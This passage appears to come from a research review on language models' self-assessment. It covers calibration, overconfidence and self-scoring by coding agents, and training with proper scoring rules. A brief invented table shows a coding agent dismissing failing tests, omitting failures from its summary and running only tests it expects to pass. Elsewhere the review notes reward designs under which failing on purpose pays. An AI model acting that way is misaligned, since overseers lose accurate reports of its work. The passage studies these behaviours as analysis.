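Reading a finished patch seemed to help Kaddour's agents very little in judging success, even though a patch contains much more evidence than a task description. After reading the patches, agents running on Gemini 3 Pro estimated an average success rate of 77%, but the true rate was 22%. For all three models, estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after reading the patch. For GPT, the AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after. With only 100 tasks, differences this small could be chance.

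One case shows how reading a patch might mislead an agent about its chance of success. The task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. An agent that had seen only the task and the existing code estimated a 45% chance of success, because the patch depended on an exact setting name that the agent could not look up. A reviewing agent read the patch, found that the logic seemed sound, and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

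Telling the reviewer to look for bugs produced the best calibration. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The ordinary reviewer gave one failed patch to a library catalogue's search function an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, after noticing that a later step would still drop the new field from the results.

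But a bug-hunting prompt can also make a model more pessimistic about every patch. It lowered GPT's confidence by 12 points on faulty patches and 11 on working ones, so it barely helped to tell them apart. Anyone with a record of past results could have made the same correction by subtracting 11 or 12 points, without paying for a second review. Claude's confidence fell by 16 points on faulty patches and 8 on working ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. These two models may have been finding real faults, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant for either model. Bug-hunting also cost 52 cents per patch instead of 23.

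Some newer agents overrate their work, while others underrate it. In 2026, researchers had two coding tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, rebuild whole programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, then score their own work from 0 to 100 without seeing the hidden tests. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, consistently overrated its work and gave several programs scores in the mid-90s when they had earned less than 50. Claude Code, running Opus 5, usually underrated its work by more than ten points. It gave 86 to each of two programs that had scored 99.5 and 96.7.

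Part of this contrast arises because Opus 5's programs passed about 97% of the tests and Sol's about 82%, which left Opus 5 almost no room to overrate itself. When both agents tried to rebuild the PHP programming language, they scored 7% and 14.5% but both guessed about 70%, so Opus 5 overrated itself there too. This may be the hard-easy effect again, with self-scores that vary too little with the quality of the work.

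### How people compare

Overconfidence is common in people too, so the more useful comparison is whether people revise their estimates better after doing a task. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, tested this with a drawing game and with trivia questions that had two possible answers. Participants first did a short practice round in which they learned the correct answers. They then predicted their score for the main round, completed it without feedback, and estimated how many they had got right. These are the averages:

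| Test | Participant | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| 22 trivia questions | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| 22 trivia questions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
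| 22 trivia questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

In the drawing game, people's estimates became more accurate with experience, while both models' estimates became less accurate. Gemini had seen the answers to five practice sketches before making its first prediction. It recognises fewer than one sketch in 20, so it probably got nearly all five wrong, yet it predicted that it would recognise half of the next 20.

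In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a university article about the research, Bittel writes that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. This is true of the drawing game but not of the trivia. In the trivia, both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their true scores, while people ended up estimating a score below the 11 they could expect from tossing a coin. On a third test, with questions whose answers were not online, Haiku's estimates improved slightly again and Sonnet's got worse.

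Cash and colleagues suggest that people draw on feelings that models lack, such as how easily an answer came to mind. That would explain the drawing game but not Haiku's improvement. It also fits poorly with the probe results described earlier, which suggest that models may have something like these cues but fail to use them. The models in this comparison are old.

### What happens when the evidence is a clock

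Estimating how long a job will take is a useful test case because the evidence a model lacks is easy to identify. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that a model can learn from text how long tasks take people, but it cannot observe its own speed or the passing of time. The same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds to produce on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a home computer, but the model's context would be identical in both cases.

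Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how long each of 68 short tasks would take them. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times. The other two, both small open models, tended to guess too low, and their guesses had no significant relation to the actual times.

Finishing the task did not make estimates of how long it had taken much more accurate. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for responses that had taken eight. On longer jobs with tools, it underestimated, giving 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes. Because the error changes direction with the type of job, no single correction could fix it.

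The researchers who tested Claude Code and Codex found similar errors in forecasts of how long tasks would take. On successful runs across a broad set of tasks, Claude Fable 5's forecasts were about three times too long and GPT-5.6 Sol's about ten times. But once they had finished, agents that could call a tool for the elapsed time were right about it almost every time. Agents without that tool were still only a few per cent off, because their sessions were full of timestamps from files and commands, and many agents searched for them. Estimates became much worse when the researchers gave the models a bare transcript outside the coding tool, and the errors doubled again when the researchers removed every mention of time.

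Lack of evidence is therefore a good explanation for bad estimates of elapsed time, since supplying the evidence fixes them. It is less certain that supplying evidence would also fix estimates of success. A clock reading gives the elapsed time directly, like the finished scores that models copied perfectly in the previous section, but a model has to infer whether a repair is correct from clues such as a passing test or a clean error log. A clock reading also doesn't show how long the next job will take.

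### False feedback and opposition

If models do respond to feedback, they may respond to false feedback as well. Experiment 4 of MIRROR, the set of experiments by Wang, compared true with fabricated feedback in 15 models, using 320 task templates. After the feedback, a model bet points on its answers in the domain the feedback had covered and in an unrelated domain. Wang calculated an adaptation index:

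index = average bet in the related domain − average bet in the unrelated domain

For ten of the 15 models, the index was within 0.03 of zero. Wang concludes that experience does not update models' self-knowledge.

The index cannot support a conclusion that strong, because a model that cut all its bets by the same amount after bad feedback would score zero even though it had clearly reacted. The index could also be above zero for a model that didn't react to feedback but always bet more on arithmetic than on social questions. Comparing bets before and after the feedback would avoid both problems.

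Wang measured the effect of false feedback by dividing each model's index after fabricated feedback by its index after true feedback. This ratio means little when the index is close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ratio, 2.97, but its index was only 0.013, so the ratio is weak evidence that false feedback affected it three times as much as true feedback. Gemma 3 12B had the largest index, 0.17, and a ratio of 0.89, so it reacted about equally to true and false feedback. Reacting equally is a fault only if the model had some way to tell which feedback was false.

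Debate gives a model a different kind of evidence, because an opponent's argument may reveal a weakness even if no one declares a winner. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models. Each debater gave three speeches and privately stated its chance of winning after each one. Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100%, and an average above 50% across all debaters would indicate overconfidence, even without an answer key.

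On average, the models put their chance of winning at 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by giving themselves at least a 75% chance. The researchers then had models debate copies of themselves and told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. The average estimate still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

The average rose by only 7.1 percentage points, from exactly 50% to 57.1%. Opening averages for individual models ranged from 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for GPT-4o mini. Most of the rise came after the second speech, and the change after the third was not statistically significant. AI judges favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time, so a particular debater could have had good reason to move away from 50%. But when one copy's chance of winning rises, the other's falls by the same amount, so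 the rise in the average has to be an error.

The debaters' estimates may have risen because the latest argument in each debater's context window was always its own. Each gave its estimate after writing its speech but before seeing the opponent's speech for that round. A careful debater would allow for the reply it had not yet seen. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to explicitly consider why the opponent could win, the estimates rose by only about three points, from 67.0% to 70.1%.

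### Why the estimates stay wrong

Missing evidence explains many of these errors. Barkan's agents could not see the hidden tests, Cash's participants had no feedback in the main round, and models without a clock cannot measure time. In such cases a model has to rely on written accounts of similar tasks. But missing evidence cannot explain why Gemini predicted ten correct sketches right after its practice round. It is also a poor explanation for the errors of GPT-4.1, which saw a verdict on every job it accepted.

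Those cases look more like ignored evidence, but models don't always ignore it. They read clocks correctly, lower their confidence after explicit errors and, in some cases, accept fewer jobs after failing. They seem to respond best to evidence that bears directly on the question, and worse when they have to infer their chances of success from many weak signals or weigh a few failures against a strong first impression.

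A model's own earlier output can distort that weighing. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) shows this directly in six small models. When a failed tool call and its error message were in the context window, the models became more likely to write the same call again. They reproduced it exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the call being in the context, regardless of the result. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, including failed attempts.

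A similar tendency to follow text already in the context could help explain why debaters grew more confident after their own speeches and why Sonnet's confidence gradually rose on repairs that would fail. However, copying a command is not the same as believing that it will work, and larger models may be less prone to copying.

Whether the model wrote the work itself seems to matter less. Kaddour and colleagues had models review one another's patches. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT's patches succeeded more often, so both preferences may partly reflect real quality. Reviewers were overconfident about every model's patches, which suggests that plausible code can mislead a model no matter which model wrote it.

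Feedback may also make models more cautious without teaching them where they are weak. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether word pairs had come from outside or from their own imagination. Corrective feedback lowered their confidence, but they were no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. The same description fits GPT's reaction to the bug-hunting prompt and Claude's falling confidence midway through repair jobs. It may also fit the Sonnet models in the paid-work game, whose profits rose while their ranking of the jobs hardly changed.

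General caution helps a model that starts out overconfident, as those profits show. But it would harm a model like Opus 5, which already underrates most of its good work and would start turning down jobs it could do. One way to tell caution from learning is to give a model a long run of successes, which should make it more confident if it is learning. Another is to let it fail only at database jobs and see whether it stays willing to take other jobs.

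## Training a model on its own results

Training a model on its results, unlike putting them in the context window, has effects that outlast the conversation. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers and have the model attempt each one several times.
2. Score every attempt.
3. Turn the scores into a label for each question, such as "solve" if at least one of five attempts was right and "delegate" if none was.
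4. Show the model each question again, without the attempts, and train it to give the label before it answers.

Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) predictor in much the same way. The model uses the same weights to solve questions and to predict labels, so step 4 can change its ability to solve them. Suppose a model solves a problem in three of five attempts, which earns the label "solve". If training on thousands of labels then weakens its mathematics, it may fail all of five more attempts. The label was correct when the developer made it, but it no longer matches the model's ability.

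### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues measured how serious this problem is. They trained four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights and two OLMo2 models with 7 and 13 billion. The mathematics questions ranged from school arithmetic to competition problems, with 2,260 for training and 490 for testing. The science questions were multiple-choice, with 3,266 for training and 700 for testing. For each question, the model chose whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system.

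Without training, models delegated too little. In a preliminary test that also included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 models, every model chose to solve more of the mathematics problems itself than it got right, and some chose to solve nearly all of them.

The researchers compared three kinds of supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce a text prepared in advance. In the first, the text was just the label. In the second, it was the model's own explanation of why the label was right, followed by the label. The third was the same as the second, except that a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the explanations.

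They also tried reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 replies to each question, each containing an explanation and a decision, and a program scored each reply +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't. Training made the replies that beat the group's average more likely. If all 16 replies contained the same decision, none beat the average and the model learned nothing from that question. This was common at first because the Qwen3 models nearly always chose to solve, so the researchers started those models on questions where the replies disagreed. For Qwen3-4B, these were only 183 of the 2,260 mathematics problems.

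After training, they had each model attempt the test questions five more times and judged its decisions against the new results. Their measure was macro F1, which gives equal weight to how well a model identifies questions it should solve and questions it should delegate. Always choosing "solve" would have earned the untrained Qwen3-4B 0.43 on mathematics, and perfect decisions would earn 1. They also measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. These are the results for mathematics:

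| Training | Macro F1, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy kept, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy kept, average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 100% |
| Bare labels | 0.41 | 13% | 34% |
| Own explanations and labels | 0.65 | 95% | 88% |
| Larger model's explanations and labels | 0.64 | 96% | 91% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 101% |

With bare labels, the models kept an average of 34% of their accuracy, but the results varied widely. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B kept 89% and 84%, while the other four models kept between 2% and 13%. For Qwen3-8B, bare labels produced a macro F1 of 0.76, close to the 0.77 from reinforcement learning. But larger models did not reliably keep their accuracy, since Qwen3-14B kept only 7% in science.

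It is less clear why bare labels do so much damage. A model that practises answering hard questions with a single word may do the same when asked to solve them, but the researchers did not test this. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was also ten times higher for supervised training than for reinforcement learning. The researchers later tried lower rates and other gentler methods, but only with the larger model's explanations, so it is unknown whether bare labels would do less harm at a lower rate.

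### Why the old labels stop being true

Yang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-4B through three passes over the science questions. With bare labels, its decisions increasingly matched the original labels, but its accuracy collapsed after the first pass, so its decisions matched its *current* ability less and less.

A model can agree with every label it was trained on and still misjudge its current abilities. Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 questions, and training teaches it exactly which 70 but also reduces its ability until it can solve only 14 of them. It still attempts all 70 and delegates the other 30, as the original labels say it should. Only 44 of its 100 decisions are now right (14 attempts and 30 delegations). Supervised training measures error against the original labels, so it does not penalise the 56 wrong decisions.

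Reinforcement learning had the same weakness, because its rewards also came from the old labels. It worked better because the model's ability barely changed, so the labels stayed accurate. Neither method made the model responsive to its current results. If something else had weakened the model during training, reinforcement learning would also have kept rewarding decisions that no longer matched the model's ability.

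Reinforcement learning probably changes a model's abilities less than supervised training does, because it adjusts the probabilities of replies the model already writes, while supervised training can teach the model to produce text it would rarely write. Yang and colleagues also added a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

A stable average can hide gains on some questions and losses on others, so the researchers compared the labels before and after reinforcement learning. Across eight comparisons in mathematics and coding, 4.5% of labels changed. This is no more than chance would produce, since about 5.4% would differ between two sets of five attempts by an unchanged model. With 32 attempts per question, the researchers found a significant change in the success rate in only 32 of 4,848 cases.

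Reinforcement learning's advantage went beyond preserving ability. In a separate comparison on the two smallest Qwen3 models, a gentler supervised method that trained only a small set of added weights kept about 99% to 100% of the models' accuracy. But its macro F1 on mathematics was 0.73 and 0.62, against 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning. A classifier that read the models' activations without changing them scored about 0.70.

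After supervised training, a model may choose to solve about the right number of questions but pick the wrong ones. Qwen3-4B, trained on the larger model's explanations, chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had chosen to solve every problem. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% were right.

### How much the trained models know about themselves

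Some of what the models learned carried over to new subjects and new problems. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen3-1.7B raised its macro F1 on Python problems from 0.36 to 0.64. On a new set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 91% of the easiest group and 6% of the hardest.

That pattern could come from recognising which problems are generally hard. To separate this from self-knowledge, Yang and colleagues ran both Qwen models and an unrelated model, OLMoE, 32 times on each of 722 coding problems. After they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the Qwen models' decisions about whether to delegate still correlated with their own success at 0.22 to 0.32. When they controlled for the Qwen models' own success instead, those decisions correlated with OLMoE's success at only 0.04 to 0.09. The decisions were also better than a rule that delegated the problems OLMoE failed most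 often.

This is good evidence that the models learned more than what is hard for OLMoE. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because one unrelated model's results predict what is hard for a Qwen model much less accurately than a near-identical model's would.

A simpler alternative to training is to have the model answer the question five times and see how often the answers agree. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, this scored 0.78, close to the 0.80 from reinforcement learning. On science it scored 0.75, well above the trained model's 0.64. But the agreement method needs five full solutions, while the trained model needed only about 150 to 185 tokens to decide. Training is therefore most useful when each attempt takes a lot of computation, as on long repair jobs, but Yang and colleagues tested only short questions.

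The trained decisions helped in practice. When a much larger model answered the mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B declined, the pair got 80% correct. Sending the larger model the same number of problems, chosen at random, would have produced 72%.

A "solve" label also promises less than it seems to. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in five is

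1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

About two-thirds of such problems would get the label "solve", although a user who asks once will usually get a wrong answer.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

A model that states a probability can distinguish a 20% chance of success from a 90% chance. To train it to do so, the developer needs a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest average reward when the stated probability, p, equals the true chance of success, q. The Brier score is proper because its average penalty, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), is smallest when p = q. Exaggerating or understating the chance therefore lowers the model's average reward. The simpler rule that Fang and colleagues tried in their calibration game is not proper, because it favours claiming 100% whenever q is above 50%.

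The Brier score alone has a different problem as a training reward. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combined it with a reward for being correct:

reward = y − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward simplifies to

q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (p − q)²

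The model gets its highest average score, q², by choosing the answer with the highest q and stating p = q. An answer with a lower q never scores better on average when the model states its confidence honestly.

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it fails in this combination because its penalties have no upper limit. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence would earn an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. Giving an answer it knows is wrong, with 0% confidence, would earn zero, so the model would do better by failing on purpose.

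### What the combined reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward for correctness only. They tested both on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

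| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. It also improved discrimination, which adding a record of past confidence to the prompt had not consistently done. On unfamiliar questions, calibration error halved but remained large. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA error just from 0.37 to 0.34.

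The advantage over other methods was less consistent in mathematics. Training with the combined reward gave a calibration error of 0.10, the same as a separate classifier trained on the correctness-only model's graded solutions. But the classifier was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A short supervised phase before reinforcement learning closed that gap but lowered accuracy on other subjects by about seven points.

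This method largely avoids stale labels during training because it scores each confidence against the answer the model has just given, so the evidence changes as the model changes. Damani and colleagues suggest that having to keep up with its own improvement may also help the model's calibration carry over to new questions.

However, the model reports this confidence after the attempt, which is too late to help it decide whether to accept a job. A developer could ask for the probability first and score it after the attempt, but this would change the incentives. For a stated probability p, the reward would be 2p higher for success than for failure. That difference is 1.8 at 90% but only 0.2 at 10%, so training would give the model little incentive to solve questions it expected to fail. A larger reward for correctness would reduce this problem.

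### How reinforcement learning harms calibration, and how to repair it

Most current models go through reinforcement learning that rewards only correct or preferred answers. In Damani's experiment, rewarding only correctness had an extreme effect on stated confidence. The resulting model was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would get the same calibration error and AUROC. The same holds for the other six sets. Training still lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA, from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose towards the model's inflated confidence. On unfamiliar questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

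Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, offer an explanation based on the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. Suppose the evidence available to a model supports answer A with 70% probability and answer B with 30%. Supervised training on correct answers uses the logarithmic score, so it pushes the model's probabilities towards 70% and 30%. Reinforcement learning rewards whichever answer succeeds more often. Always answering A earns 0.70 on average, while choosing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns only

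0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%. This makes the model more accurate, but the probability no longer shows how uncertain the answer is.

Their experiment gives stronger evidence that training can repair calibration than that training can damage it. They started with a Qwen3-4B model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the answer options, or to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. They then trained separate copies in different ways on the same seven kinds of task. Supervised training lowered the average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879.

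More reinforcement learning did not make calibration worse. The calibration error fell slightly, to 0.135, and AUROC stayed at about 0.81. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower error to higher accuracy, which is plausible. They had no version of the model from before its original reinforcement learning, so they can't show how much that stage harmed calibration. They also tested the model on the same kinds of task they had used to train it, so the repair may be weaker on unfamiliar tasks.

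The repaired confidence was much more useful for deciding when to look something up. The researchers had the model consult documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Before the repair, nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. After the repair, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so the researchers could control the trade-off between the number of lookups and accuracy.

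Supervised training repaired calibration here but ruined most of Yang's models. One likely reason for the difference is that Xie and colleagues also trained the model to solve the tasks, using its own correct solutions for mathematics and trivia. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 92.5% to 94.6% when they used the model's own solutions, but fell to 83.1% when they used the original written solutions. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues added practice at solving problems to supervised training, their two smallest Qwen3 models kept 95% and 100% of their accuracy in mathematics, although the smaller one kept only 82% in science.

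### Training on broader questions about behaviour

Zeng and colleagues also trained models on the kinds of self-prediction that their test covers. They built the training set from about 100 public datasets, leaving out the four they used for testing. A second language model proposed changes to each prompt, and the researchers recorded how the model being trained answered both versions. When a change did not have the intended effect, the second model revised it and tried again.

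Reinforcement learning on a mixture of these questions raised the average skill of all three models tested: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Training on one kind of question often helped with others, though unevenly. Supervised training on the same data carried over poorly to new kinds of question, and later reinforcement learning did not fix this. In a harder version, models learned to predict how a judge would score a long conversation after a change partway through. This made Llama and GPT-OSS better at the ordinary questions but Qwen worse at them.

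The researchers also tested whether labels become inaccurate as training changes the model. For most kinds of question, they recorded the model's behaviour once, before training. In a comparison run, they measured it again at intervals, using the partly trained model. Updating the labels made no significant difference. However, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which left most behaviour intact, so the result is weak evidence about larger updates.

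Better self-prediction did not require privileged access. After Qwen and Llama were trained to predict how often prompt changes would alter an answer, Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B did have an advantage in predicting themselves, so the evidence is mixed, but a model's general ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

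### Renewing the labels during training

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, built renewal into their training method. Their model answers an open-ended request and predicts the marks from 0 to 9 that a judge, GPT-5.4, will give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Training alternates between two phases:

- **Reinforcement learning** rewards the model for good answers and for accurate predictions of the marks.
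- **Supervised training** takes the answers from the previous phase, replaces the model's predicted marks with the judge's actual ones, and trains the model only on those marks, leaving out the text of the answer.

The alternation matters because the first phase changes the model's answers. If the model learned to predict marks only at the start, it would have learned from answers it no longer writes. Training only on the marks also limits the damage to the model's answers. When the researchers removed this restriction, answer quality fell on all four test sets.

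They repeated the cycle 15 times using 160 different requests. On one test set, the calibration score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 0.63 to 0.73, equivalent to the typical error falling from about 1.8 marks to 1.3. Reinforcement learning alone reached 0.68 with about 5,000 requests. The improvement held when other judges marked the answers, and the method also worked on Llama-3-8B.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability was already present and training only brought it out. Part of their evidence is that the judge's mark was among the untrained model's five most probable marks 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five marks chosen at random. That baseline is too easy to beat because the judge gives some marks much more often than others. Always listing the five most common marks would also beat 50%, without any knowledge of the particular answer. Each condition was run only once, and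 the model was predicting a judge's opinion, which is different from predicting whether an answer is correct.

### How often labels need renewing

The right interval between renewals depends on how much an update changes the model, so these experiments don't support a fixed schedule. Zeng and colleagues used small updates, which made renewal unnecessary. In Yang's experiment with bare labels, the labels were badly out of date after one pass through the training data.

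Replacing one model with another is a larger change. Yang and colleagues tested this by pairing one trained model's decisions with another's problem-solving. Qwen3-1.7B could solve 78.2% of the mathematics problems, and its own trained decisions sent it 78.5%. Decisions trained for Qwen3-8B would have sent it 89.2%, which is 11 points too many. Qwen3-4B's own decisions and those trained for the 8B model both sent it about seven points too many. The 4B and 8B models had almost the same accuracy, so old labels may remain usable when an update leaves overall ability about the same. But these totals don't show whether the borrowed decisions picked the right problems.

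A developer can check for stale labels without redoing them all. Relabelling Yang's 2,260 mathematics training problems would take 11,300 attempts, while testing the 490 held-out problems takes 2,450. The developer then compares the new labels with the old ones, allowing for chance. If q is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of a "solve" label is s = 1 − (1 − q)⁵, and two labels from an unchanged model disagree with probability

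2s(1 − s)

Chance disagreement is 44% for problems the model solves 20% of the time (q = 20%) and less than 0.1% at q = 80%, so most of it comes from problems that the model rarely solves. With 500 to 700 questions, Yang and colleagues could rule out changes of more than about two or three percentage points beyond those expected by chance.

If the check shows that the model has become better or worse by a similar amount on all kinds of questions, the developer can adjust the model's stated probabilities without retraining it. If the model now succeeds on different questions, the developer needs to collect new labels, train it again and repeat the check, because the extra training also changes the weights. It makes sense to train self-assessment after any training meant to improve ability. The developer also needs to repeat the check after changing the harness or the limit on reasoning, even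 though the weights stay the same.

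## Does self-deception about ability prevent improvement?

A model can misjudge its abilities because it has seen no results or because its results are out of date. New results would correct both errors. The error would be harder to correct if the model had good evidence of a weakness and explained it away, as people sometimes do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) cites a 1726 sermon in which Joseph Butler argued that people who deceive themselves about their character and conduct find it harder to change.

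### What self-deception is

In *Self-Deception*, Van Leeuwen (2013) describes a self-deceived person as someone whom a motive leads to believe something false, even though they are aware at some level of information that points to the truth. The false belief therefore does not come just from stupidity or lack of information. In Van Leeuwen's example, a businesswoman sees signs that her business will fail, but maintains that things are picking up and takes out a loan.

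Traditional accounts treat self-deception like deceiving someone else, which is intentional and requires the deceiver to know the truth. Self-deceivers would then have to believe something and its opposite at the same time, and fall for a trick they knew was a trick. One reply to these puzzles is that self-deception takes time. An official might destroy the records of a crime, forge a diary, forget doing so, and a year later sincerely conclude from the diary that she is innocent. Another reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* attributes to Donald Davidson, is that a person can hold two contradictory beliefs as long as they stay separate in the mind.

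Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argues that neither the intention nor the contradictory beliefs are necessary. He offers four conditions that are together enough for self-deception:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats the relevant evidence in a way that a motive has biased.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief.
4. The evidence the person has supports the opposite belief better.

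Mele lists four ways in which a motive can bias the handling of evidence. In the table, the examples about people are his and the ones about a coding agent are invented:

| Way of slanting | A person | A coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Playing down unwelcome evidence | An author decides that the referees who rejected his article misunderstood it | It dismisses a failing test as unreliable |
| Reading unwelcome evidence as welcome | A student thinks a classmate who won't date him is playing hard to get | It takes a new error message as a sign that the fix is nearly finished |
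| Looking away | A wife's attention shifts whenever she starts to think about her husband's possible affair | It leaves the failures out of its summary |
| Searching selectively | A historian scours Plato for passages that support her own view | It runs only the tests it expects to pass |

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that people who believe their own false claims do not show the signs of conscious lying and avoid the mental effort of lying. Critics reply that people are poor at detecting lies anyway, so there would be little to gain from self-deception. Mele adds that the theory works better if self-deceived people do not also hold a hidden true belief, since that belief might produce signs of its own.

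People can also deceive themselves into beliefs they do not want, as when a jealous husband becomes convinced on little evidence that his wife is having an affair. Philosophers call this "twisted" self-deception. It matters here because several recent models underrate themselves, and an account of flattering errors alone would not cover them.

### What could serve as a motive in a model

Mele's conditions require a motive, and it is unclear whether language models have motives. A training reward could play a similar role if it favoured a particular self-description whether or not it was true. If the people who rate a model's replies preferred ones that sound capable, training would make such replies more likely, including replies that explain away a failed test. Raters who preferred modesty would push the model towards underrating its abilities, which would be something like twisted self-deception.

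Penalties could have the same effect. Mele suggests that people demand less evidence for a belief when being wrong would do them little harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and would hate to believe wrongly that exploited farmers produce it. He needs much more evidence to be convinced that they do than that they don't. Suppose training deducts one point when a model wrongly claims that it can do a task and four points when it wrongly denies it. If its chance of success is p, the model loses an average of (1 − p) points by claiming the ability and 4p points by denying it, so it does better by saying "I can" whenever p is above 20%.

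A model that follows this rule might still estimate p correctly and slant only its statements. Such a model meets Mele's conditions for self-deception only if the incentive affects how it handles the evidence.

Many errors that look like self-deception have no motive. Mele calls these "cold" biases, which include giving too much weight to vivid information and searching mainly for evidence that confirms a hypothesis. The small models that repeated failed tool calls because the calls were in their context are probably an example. The debaters whose confidence rose after reading their own speeches may be another.

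An experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, which Mele describes, shows how to distinguish the two kinds of bias. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine increased women's risk of a disease associated with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced. In another version, where the danger was modest, this difference between the women disappeared. Everyone read the same evidence, so what each reader stood to lose probably explains the difference.

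To run a similar test on models, researchers could train one copy with a reward for sounding capable and another with a reward for sounding modest. Both copies would read the same log of successes and failures, once labelled as their own and once as another model's. If they disagreed only when the log was labelled as their own, the reward would have biased how they judge themselves. If they disagreed equally under both labels, training would have made one copy more optimistic in general. The self-assessment experiments described so far don't separate these possibilities, so they show many false self-assessments but no clear case of self-deception.

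Developers can also try to train a model to avoid self-deception. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith describe the character that the company wants its Claude models to have. They count "refusing to deceive yourself" as part of honesty, along with not deceiving others. They also want Claude to express no more and no less confidence than it has, and to try to predict its own behaviour accurately. Anxiety about failure is a possible motive for self-deception. Askell and Carlsmith say that a person who is anxious about failing often behaves worse than one who is self-assured, because "fear distorts judgment", and they hope Claude can take responsibility for mistakes without such anxiety.

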